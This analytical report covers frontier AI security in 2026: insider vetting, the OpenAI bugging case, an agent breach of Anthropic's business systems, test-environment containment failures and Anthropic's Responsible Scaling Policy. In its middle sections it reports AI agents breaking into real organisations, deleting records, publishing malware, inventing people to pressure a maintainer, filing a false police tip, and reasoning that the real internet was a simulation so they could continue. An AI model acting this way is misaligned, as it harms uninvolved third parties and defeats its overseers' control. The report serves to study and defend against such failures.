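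Two insiders can still collude to get around two-person approval. NIST's commentary, which Thiergart and colleagues reprint, suggests rotating the duty to reduce this risk. Choosing the approver at random would also help. If a dishonest employee and one accomplice were among 50 authorised people, the accomplice would be chosen to approve the employee's request only one time in 49, and each attempt with anyone else could expose the employee.

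Two-person approval probably fails more often because approvers get bored than because they conspire. A custodian who sees 200 routine requests a day will stop reading them, so a company should require two people for only a short list of commands. NIST warns about emergencies in which waiting for a second approval could endanger the public, so it would make sense to let one person shut a model down but require two to restart it.

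### The recording device at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 US authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia, and accused him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device in San Francisco* (2026), OpenAI staff found the device around 30 September and concluded it had been there for about two days. Prosecutors say cameras recorded him near the room, which he was not authorised to enter. They also say security staff later found a similar device in a bag with his wallet and identity card.

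Alfozan was charged only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and pleaded not guilty in November (ifeng, *OpenAI conference-room bugging case*, 2026, in Chinese). The prosecution and defence also disagree about whether he had any link to a foreign government. In October a judge ordered him held as a flight risk after prosecutors cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026).

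On 24 November the same judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes a defence motion saying that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence wrongly assumed the investigation was complete. The trial is due to start in January.

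Even if every allegation is true, this was not an attempt to steal weights. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed the weights. But a recorder in a meeting room could still capture training methods, which can leak through conversations, according to RAND's 2026 work on algorithmic insights.

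The case is a reason to protect meeting rooms as well as server halls, and to take seriously the rule that nobody should be alone in a sensitive room. It provides little evidence about vetting. Background checks cover a person's past, and someone with a clean record can still turn against the company or start working for someone else after joining.

### Cathedral and Anthropic's business systems

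In the second October case, an outside security startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was founded by former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic used.

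The agents reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and staff messages about advanced models, according to ifeng's *AI startup founded by former DOGE members says it breached Anthropic's internal systems* (2026, in Chinese), which draws on the *Washington Post*. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or the weights.

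Cathedral called the result a wake-up call because weaknesses in ordinary business software had been enough to endanger one of the most advanced AI companies. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme (which pays outsiders to report flaws) and failed to disclose everything it did. It added that Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

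Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the *Post*. He considered the problem significant and common to many companies, but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. That seems a fair reading of both sides' accounts.

Reassuringly, the break-in to the sales and personnel systems did not expose the weights. But Anthropic cut off the access on the day Cathedral reported it, and its monitoring had already flagged some of the activity, so the test can't show how far a patient intelligence service would have got from the same starting point. Such a service would also value the personnel data itself, because salaries and private messages could help it choose which employees to approach.

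### What a company can't check

A company can ask an applicant about foreign contacts, call referees and search public records, but it can't see an intelligence agency's files. It also can't grant a security clearance. According to RAND's work on government vetting, a federal agency has to sponsor the applicant, and the applicant's official duties must require access to classified information. Model weights are not classified, so most AI researchers can't get a clearance through their work.

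This matters most against the attacker SL5 is meant to stop. A state that spends years placing someone in a company can make sure that person's public record looks clean. Thiergart and colleagues call their sensitivity levels the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, and list as an open question whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5. They consider dual authorisation especially important because of this weakness in vetting.

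The SL5 Task Force is developing two approaches to vetting staff. In the first, a formal partnership, the government would investigate staff and decide whom to clear. The Task Force expects this to give the strongest assurance, but it might require a new law. In the second, companies could use the sensitivity levels without the government's participation, though they would benefit greatly if the government shared information.

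Nevo favours a larger role for the state and includes personnel security in his proposed national programme. The US government took a step in this direction in June 2026, when a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. The memorandum listed help with vetting among the possible forms of assistance.

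Government vetting can also fail. Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, had a top-secret clearance. There is still a strong case for government help in vetting the few people who could move the weights or disable a model's safeguards. The case is much weaker for everyone else, because the checks have drawbacks.

### Privacy and employment law

Most leading American AI companies are based in California. An employer there that commissions an outside investigation of an applicant must explain the investigation's scope, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it is about.

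Lyons has a point, since a spy could learn from the report what investigators had missed. But the right to a copy lets an honest applicant correct a mistake, and mistakes would be common. If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, and a check flags 90 per cent of spies and 1 per cent of everyone else, it would flag about ten innocent people for every spy.

Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state procedures for a narrow set of AI jobs. Either change would need some form of appeal, because a false match in a secret file could end someone's career.

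Monitoring raises similar problems. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the monitoring they want is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois. The company would also have to protect the resulting files on its employees' finances, foreign contacts and personal history. The Cathedral case suggests that personnel systems may be easier to break into than the systems that hold weights.

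### Foreign staff and recruitment

Strict vetting would affect foreign researchers most, and American AI companies depend on them. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Many of them may now be citizens or permanent residents, so a rule based on nationality would affect a smaller but still large share.

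Such a rule briefly took effect in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person to use two new Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees too. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues for judging people by their contacts and conduct instead. Most staff would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watchlists. Those who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would face questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts in certain countries. The few who could move raw weights would get the most rigorous scrutiny.

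This is better than a ban, which would send researchers to competitors abroad, including in China, where the government actively recruits them. It is still hard to carry out fairly. A researcher with parents in Beijing, for example, has continuing foreign contacts she did not choose. An American company may also struggle to check the background of someone who has spent their life in another country, and Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled what would count as equivalent screening for non-citizens and overseas offices.

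### Employees who raise safety concerns

NIST's commentary says that some insider crimes follow a pattern of disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues, and recommends using personnel records to spot it. An employee who keeps telling her managers that she believes the company is about to release a dangerous model could fit the same description. Some people will keep quiet if raising a concern can lead to closer monitoring or suspended access. The people with the most access may know the most about what is wrong, and they also face restrictions after they leave.

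A company can reduce this risk by stating in its access agreements that employees remain free to report safety problems to regulators or the board. Someone outside the employee's management chain should also review any suspension that follows a complaint. A spy could pose as a whistleblower, but reporting that a model is dangerous doesn't require taking a copy of the weights, so the company can strictly control who handles the weights while placing looser limits on what employees say.

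## Test environments that failed to contain models in 2026

The measures described so far mostly guard against theft, but isolation also has to stop a model from acting on systems its developer never meant it to touch. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) all reported that models had acted on outside systems in unintended ways during tests or internal use. None of these incidents required stolen weights.

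### Keeping a model in

An AI agent acts by writing commands. The machines that hold the weights generate each command, a separate sandbox runs it, and the result goes back to the model, a cycle that may repeat thousands of times in one task. When people say that a model got out of its sandbox, they usually mean that its commands reached outside systems. The weights can stay in place while this happens, so a company could protect them perfectly and still lose control of what the model does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists theft of the weights and "our own models hacking out" as separate risks.

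| Measure | Against a thief | Against a model under test |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Blocks remote access | Blocks the way to outside systems |
| Cap on outgoing data | Makes copying the weights very slow | Barely slows an attack, which needs little data |
| Encrypted weights | Make a stolen file useless without the key | No effect, because the model is running normally |
| Staff vetting and guards | Make it harder to plant or recruit an insider | Little effect |
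| Sandbox for the model's code | Helps only if the thief works through the model | The main barrier |
| Live monitoring of the model's actions | Can reveal a hijacked account | Can stop a run before it does harm |

Tests of hacking ability place the greatest demands on a sandbox. Developers tell the model to look for ways into other machines, and they usually switch off the filters that block hacking in their products to measure the most the model can do. The sandbox then has to stop much of the hacking that those filters would otherwise help block.

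### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during an internal test. The test used ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures whether AI agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off its product filters and made the models less likely to refuse.

OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated". It had no direct internet access, but the models could install software through an internal server, so it wasn't air-gapped by the US government's definition. That connection had a flaw OpenAI didn't know about, which let the models reach the internet.

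They then took test answers from Hugging Face's production database. They also got into four accounts on four other services. In two of those accounts, they only read data. OpenAI said it had found no other activity by its models on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the company published its account on 16 July, five days before OpenAI did, when it did not yet know which model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. OpenAI said its own security team had also noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face was already containing the damage when the two companies made contact.

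OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the test could continue. The monitoring worked, but the decision to continue was wrong. A rule that automatically stops the test after such an alert would have spared staff from making that decision with little precedent to go on. The plan OpenAI published in August includes tighter network controls and better alerts.

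### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations.

In each test, a capture-the-flag exercise, Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network. Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, had supplied the environment. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environment connected, and neither had noticed. The models could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of the environment.

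The three incidents involved different models and different victims:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that it had deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure.
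- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and identified all three incidents the next day, although the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it initially reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have found the problem sooner by checking the connection or watching the tests live.

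The incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Developers run these tests many thousands of times, so they should expect some failures even at this low rate. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, missing from the original count, which had happened in January. It had found the incident while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

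Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. By September, Anthropic thought this reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let the model continue its task. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most re-runs.

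This makes the environment more important, because a developer can't rely on the model to notice that someone has left a connection open. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. It also says that isolation can only be one of several layers, which is fair, since the isolation planned for these tests was not actually in place.

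### Internet access on purpose

AISI tests advanced models for the British government. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a hacking test. Agents had spent parts of the previous three days taking unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August.

In this case, the sandbox kept the agents separate from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. But AISI had given the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools and partly to match what a skilled human attacker could do. Nobody had told the agents not to use that access against outsiders.

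AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5's rate of about one in five runs is far above the rate in Anthropic's records, though the tasks and the mix of models were different.

In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it and that preventing it had depended on people being vigilant.

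Some tasks contained mistakes that made them look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI thinks this pushed agents towards breaking the rules, but some agents did so even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, which came from general network monitoring rather than anything designed to watch the test. The activity had been going on for days before the alert.

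AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and admitted that it did not revisit the decision fast enough. It paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had added tighter internet controls and live monitoring and could resume most of its work.

### Real websites

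The incidents that Anthropic reported on 9 October were milder and more ordinary. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a fee or an access code, or got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

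In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide and left the name and contact fields blank. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

The models in these tests had web access, and no one had assumed an air gap. Anthropic was relying on restrictions in the models' tools and on the models' own judgement about what to do with a live form. Anthropic identified the cases itself, described their impact as minimal, and informed the White House and each agency. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

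A false police tip does far less damage than a break-in, but it is harder to prevent with security software. Such software can often recognise an attack on a server, but a model that fills in a public form is using it normally, and the harm comes from the false content.

### Should the most capable models be tested behind an air gap?

After the Hugging Face break-in, some security specialists argued that ordinary sandboxes were no longer good enough. Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, quotes Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture: "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump." Sidhu argued that agents will look for a weakness in each layer to reach the next one. Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl agreed that developers should consider air gaps. Chris Konrad of World Wide Technology,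 which sells access to a test environment, said that the industry needs a safe place to test such models.

The facts support requiring air gaps. Every incident from July to October needed a live connection to the outside, so a working air gap would have prevented them all. An air gap is also easier to verify than network settings, because an inspector can follow the cables. Anthropic and Irregular were both wrong about whether their environment was connected. An air gap would still need regular checks, since even classified networks sometimes get connected to outside networks by accident.

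For outside testers, however, the two purposes of isolation conflict. A tester such as AISI or Irregular normally reaches the model through a link to the developer's servers. Cutting that link means putting a copy of the weights inside the tester's air gap, which creates another place they could be stolen from. The developer could instead invite testers into its own isolated facility, but they would lose some independence. Anthropic's August rules for its partners are a compromise in which the sandbox normally has a link to the model and no other outside connection.

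The main objection to air gaps is that they make tests less realistic. A real attacker can look things up, download tools, open accounts and write to strangers, and a test without internet access can't measure how well a model does any of this. If a test underestimates a model's abilities, the developer may conclude that the model is below a capability threshold and protect it less than it should. Anthropic makes closed environments the default but accepts that some tests may need the internet. For those tests, it wants to work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

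In October, OpenAI replaced live internet access with a stored copy of the web while training its most advanced models, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). A company could also put such a copy behind an air gap and use it for tests. A model can read the stored pages, but it can't log in to a live service or talk a stranger into approving malicious code. This prevents the kind of harm that AISI saw, but it also means that the tests can't measure a model's ability to cause that harm.

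Actors or other models could play the strangers, but more realistic imitations make it easier for a model to justify treating a real system as fake. Anthropic's research model spent a long time checking whether its internet connection was real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet.

Labs can use a closed system with imitation targets to test whether a model can find software flaws, write attacks and move through a network, which covers much of what a hacking test is for. Closed systems should therefore be the default whenever a model's safeguards are off. Connected tests are worth the risk only for abilities that depend on live services or real people, and only with monitoring that can stop a run immediately. The new monitoring looks promising but incomplete. In Anthropic's trials, live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from the earlier incidents, but monitors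 that review records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case.

### Models that never leave the company

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said that the models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some staff wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

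The sources are anonymous, and the article gives no test results that an outsider could check. But the companies did not dismiss the concern when they replied. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic answered, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models.

The events of July support Anthropic's point. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and Anthropic's unreleased research model also broke into a company. The victims had no dealings with either model and could not opt out.

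Keeping a model internal removes some risks. Criminals can't sign up as customers, and rivals can't copy the model by collecting its answers. It also makes an air gap practical, but the company still has to disconnect the model. An internal model may be more dangerous than a public one if it has internet access, fewer filters and permission to work on the company's own code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring.

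Another drawback of never releasing a model is less outside scrutiny. AISI aims to find dangerous behaviour before models reach the public, so a company with no plans to release a model has less reason to submit it for testing.

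## What Anthropic has committed to

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, and it has revised the policy eight times since. Until February 2026, the policy set a required level of protection for each level of dangerous ability, and Anthropic promised not to proceed without that protection. In the current policy, Anthropic promises much less about how well it will protect model weights and more about what it will publish.

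### A promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sorted models and their protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

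In an account published with version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped the policy would force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that competitors would copy the idea. It had expected that one company might be unable to reach the highest levels alone, and had hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards but made the requirements less specific. The change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls the new requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". Anthropic would state how secure the weights had to be and decide for itself which measures would achieve that. This let it replace outdated measures without rewriting the policy, but made it harder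 for outsiders to check whether it was meeting its commitments.

By 2025 the policy had two thresholds for weapons and two for AI research. A model needed ASL-3 security if it could significantly help someone with a basic science background make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 security for a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. A model that could dramatically speed up AI progress would need at least ASL-4.

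Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets the aim of ASL-4 security, to stop states from stealing the weights, but lists no requirements. Anthropic had deliberately left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models. In March 2025 it also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below. Waiting for better information was reasonable for the tests, but it was a poor way to prepare buildings and chips, which take years, because a one-line aim isn't detailed enough for anyone to order an ASL-4 data centre.

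### The ASL-3 Security Standard

The ASL-3 Security Standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". To show this, Anthropic had to work out who might attack and how, then address access controls, monitoring, staffing, audits, and the security of its software and hardware from purchase to retirement. It also had to take existing guidance into account.

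The most detailed public description of these measures is a non-binding plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) kept on its policy page. To get temporary access to the weights, an engineer would have to give a reason, confirm the request on a physical security device and get another employee's approval. Researchers would work through tools that didn't expose the weights, and staff computers would run only approved software. Anthropic would also plant fake weight files to catch intruders and search its premises for hidden listening devices. Many of these measures were already in place.

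Anthropic activated its stricter ASL-3 protections in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but could not rule it out because Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests. Some outside testers said the model behaved differently from any they had tried. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the capability threshold.

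Anthropic's adoption of the ASL-3 protections is the best evidence that a commitment made in advance can work. The company wrote down a threshold, saw a model approaching it and put the protections in place before it was certain they were required. In February 2026 it reported that it had done this alone and at reasonable cost. However, the ASL-3 standard was designed to be achievable, so meeting it is weak evidence of what a company would do with a standard it could not meet at reasonable cost.

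### Which insiders count

Anthropic narrowed the standard on 14 May 2025, days before activating it. The old text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new text excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised.

Version 2.2 excludes more insiders than the word "sophisticated" suggests. It still covers what Anthropic calls basic insider risk, but defines this as the risk from insiders who have no persistent or temporary access to systems that process the weights. The standard therefore excludes an engineer who works with the weights, though it covers an accountant who tries to access them.

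Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log. ASL-3 was meant to prevent the danger of large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic considered this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (one that reliably defeats the safeguards) than from theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. For the threshold on automating AI research, Anthropic was mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require theft.

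The argument about numbers is weak because a single employee who put the weights on the internet would give everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic could patch a jailbreak but could not recall the leaked weights. Such a leak is probably less likely than a jailbreak, but RAND includes insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, so ASL-3 requires less protection against insiders than SL3 does.

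Outsiders have also questioned whether Anthropic met even the narrower standard, which covers industrial spies. Anthropic runs its models in data centres owned by large technology companies, some of which compete with it. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that if one of those companies set out to steal the weights, its staff could get physical access to the machines, and Anthropic probably couldn't stop them.

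Anthropic maintained that it met its standard. Its defenders in the discussion pointed out that the weights run inside a restricted environment that limits what the machine's owner can do, rather than sitting unencrypted on a rented server. They also said that leaving a group of attackers out of the standard doesn't mean Anthropic ignores them. Another possible defence is that a cloud provider's staff are insiders and therefore excluded. The reply was that most data-centre managers and executives have no authorised access to the weights, so Anthropic's own definition makes them basic insiders, whom the standard covers.

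Whether the criticism is correct depends on how well the restricted environment resists someone who owns the hardware. The criticism is plausible because chip makers exclude sophisticated physical attacks from their guarantees, but nobody outside Anthropic and its providers has the information to prove it.

### Version 3.0 splits the policy in two

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). For each threshold, the new version separately lists the measures Anthropic plans to carry out whatever its competitors do and those it recommends for the whole industry.

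| If a model could | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Significantly help expert-backed teams make new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers | Security roughly at SL4 |
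| Sabotage important work in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's behaviour, the monitoring and the level of risk | A strong argument that it won't, probably supported by restrictions, code review and monitoring |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Research extreme security, keep records of all critical AI development, test the model's alignment and publish reports with outside review | Security roughly at SL4, and protection against even the most privileged insiders |

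For known weapons, Anthropic's commitments nearly match its recommendations, and it expects to keep meeting them. The gap is much larger for new weapons. Anthropic thinks a developer whose model could help create them should be able to resist ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies, but it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which is aimed mainly at criminals.

The sabotage threshold has no RAND level, because the danger comes from a model the company is running on purpose. A hardened network might limit the damage, but Anthropic relies mainly on testing the model and monitoring.

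The difference is greatest for automated research. The recommendation calls for controls that would stop "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" from getting around the company's rules on how to use the model. Anthropic says these insiders include the chief executive. ASL-3, by contrast, does not require protection against engineers with access to the weights.

SL4 may be too low for this threshold. A model that could do the work of a leading AI company's researchers would surely be a top-priority target for a state, and the SL5 Task Force wrote its draft for companies close to having such a model.

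Anthropic partly addresses this by tying the required level of security to the strongest plausible attacker not bound by "a credible industry-wide safety regime". Members of such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights, so the required security could fall if the United States and China both joined one. It is optimistic to assume that members would not steal from each other, because a government can accept limits on dangerous AI and still want to copy a rival's best model.

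### Why Anthropic won't promise SL4 alone

Anthropic gave three reasons for separating its promises from its recommendations. One was that its tests were less decisive than it had expected. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models came out before such studies finished. A company can take precautions based on such evidence, but it will struggle to persuade competitors or governments to do the same.

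Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped. Anthropic said some of the protections in the old policy might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action", citing RAND's judgment that SL5 was not currently possible. The company could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

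Anthropic bases this on an argument about competition. If the most careful developer stops to improve its security while the others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast the technology advances, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to study the best models. Anthropic therefore thinks that the risk from the whole industry matters more than the risk from its own models alone.

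The SL5 example doesn't quite support the conclusion, because RAND called SL5 impossible, while Anthropic recommends SL4. SL4 is still very hard for a company that serves its models to customers over the internet, so Anthropic's refusal to guarantee it may be honest. But Anthropic could have promised to take a step between ASL-3 and SL4 by a set date without depending on anyone else, such as protecting the weights from insiders who have access to them.

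Version 3.0 does keep some firm commitments, but each depends on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic has a model that can automate research, or is about to, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay if it has to.
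- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The commitments to delay therefore apply when Anthropic is well ahead or when everyone is careful. They don't apply in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is the most likely and most dangerous situation. Even in the other cases, much depends on Anthropic's own judgment of whether its evidence about competitors is clear or strong enough.

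Critics can reply that the old promise mattered because competition would make it hard to keep. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, predicts that some people will be upset at the move away from "hard commitments". It argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post also concedes that it had been easy to think the policy was binding.

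That defence is right about the text, but the impression led governments, employees and customers to give Anthropic credit as a company that would stop if it couldn't protect a model. It is now clear that the promise was conditional. Saying so openly is better than quietly missing an ASL-4 standard, but the change is still a substantial retreat, and it came before the promise had been tested on any model at a higher level.

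### The version now in force

Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, lists version 3.4, effective from 8 July, as the latest (Anthropic, 2026). The four updates since February have left the two lists mostly unchanged. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic may pause even when its commitments about competitors don't require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, the power to demand an outside review of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

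Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new weapons. It now applies to a model that could replace the world-leading specialists (perhaps a few hundred people) whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The weapon must be comparable to COVID-19 or worse, whereas previously it had to be far worse.

Anthropic has had the most trouble defining the threshold for automated research. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly caused much of the increase.

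Anthropic illustrates doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and use it three times as efficiently. Together, these make a ninefold improvement. Doubling the speed means getting two years' progress in one, and two ninefold improvements make 81:

(3 × 3)² = 81

Version 3.4 adds that a constant pace doesn't count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. If models did most of a company's research but progress from other sources slowed by the same amount, the company would not have crossed the threshold by this measure, although its model would be extremely valuable to a thief. The definition makes more sense as a warning of runaway progress than as a trigger for protecting the weights.

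Anthropic may already have reached one of its thresholds. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, summarises a *Financial Times* report from November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. The article links this to criticism of the race towards AI that can build itself, which suggests that the threshold was the one for automated research. This is weak evidence, because the article is a second-hand summary.

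If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic would need an outside review of any Risk Report that covered the model and left out information important for judging the risk. Anthropic would not have to reach SL4, because that is only a recommendation.

### An air gap on a very small scale

Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates against which it grades its own progress. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will try to avoid weakening a goal just because it failed to meet it. One of the first goals was to start one to three "moonshot" security projects by 1 April 2026.

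Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the list of candidates from February. They included a study of confidential computing throughout a model's development, a trial of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk jobs, and a system that would let researchers use models without direct access to the weights. Another was a mock secure research environment, a very small copy of Anthropic's normal working conditions under extreme security. It would have isolated networks, limited remote connections and equally strict physical protection. Anthropic wanted to know how much such security would slow its researchers down.

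Anthropic chose the mock environment and a project on verifying models' answers. It was due to list the secure environment's requirements by 15 May, with a preliminary estimate of cost and time. On 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September because it had shifted people to more immediate security improvements. It added that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, a period in which it expected that powerful AI might arrive.

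The SL5 draft is built around isolated networks, and Anthropic had suggested a year earlier that weights might eventually need them. Now Anthropic, one of the companies most likely to need an air gap, said publicly that it doubted it could have one in time. Putting the project off was defensible, since ordinary improvements would help at once and an air gap would not. But if a company keeps putting off preparation for security measures because they take a long time, it will never have them in place.

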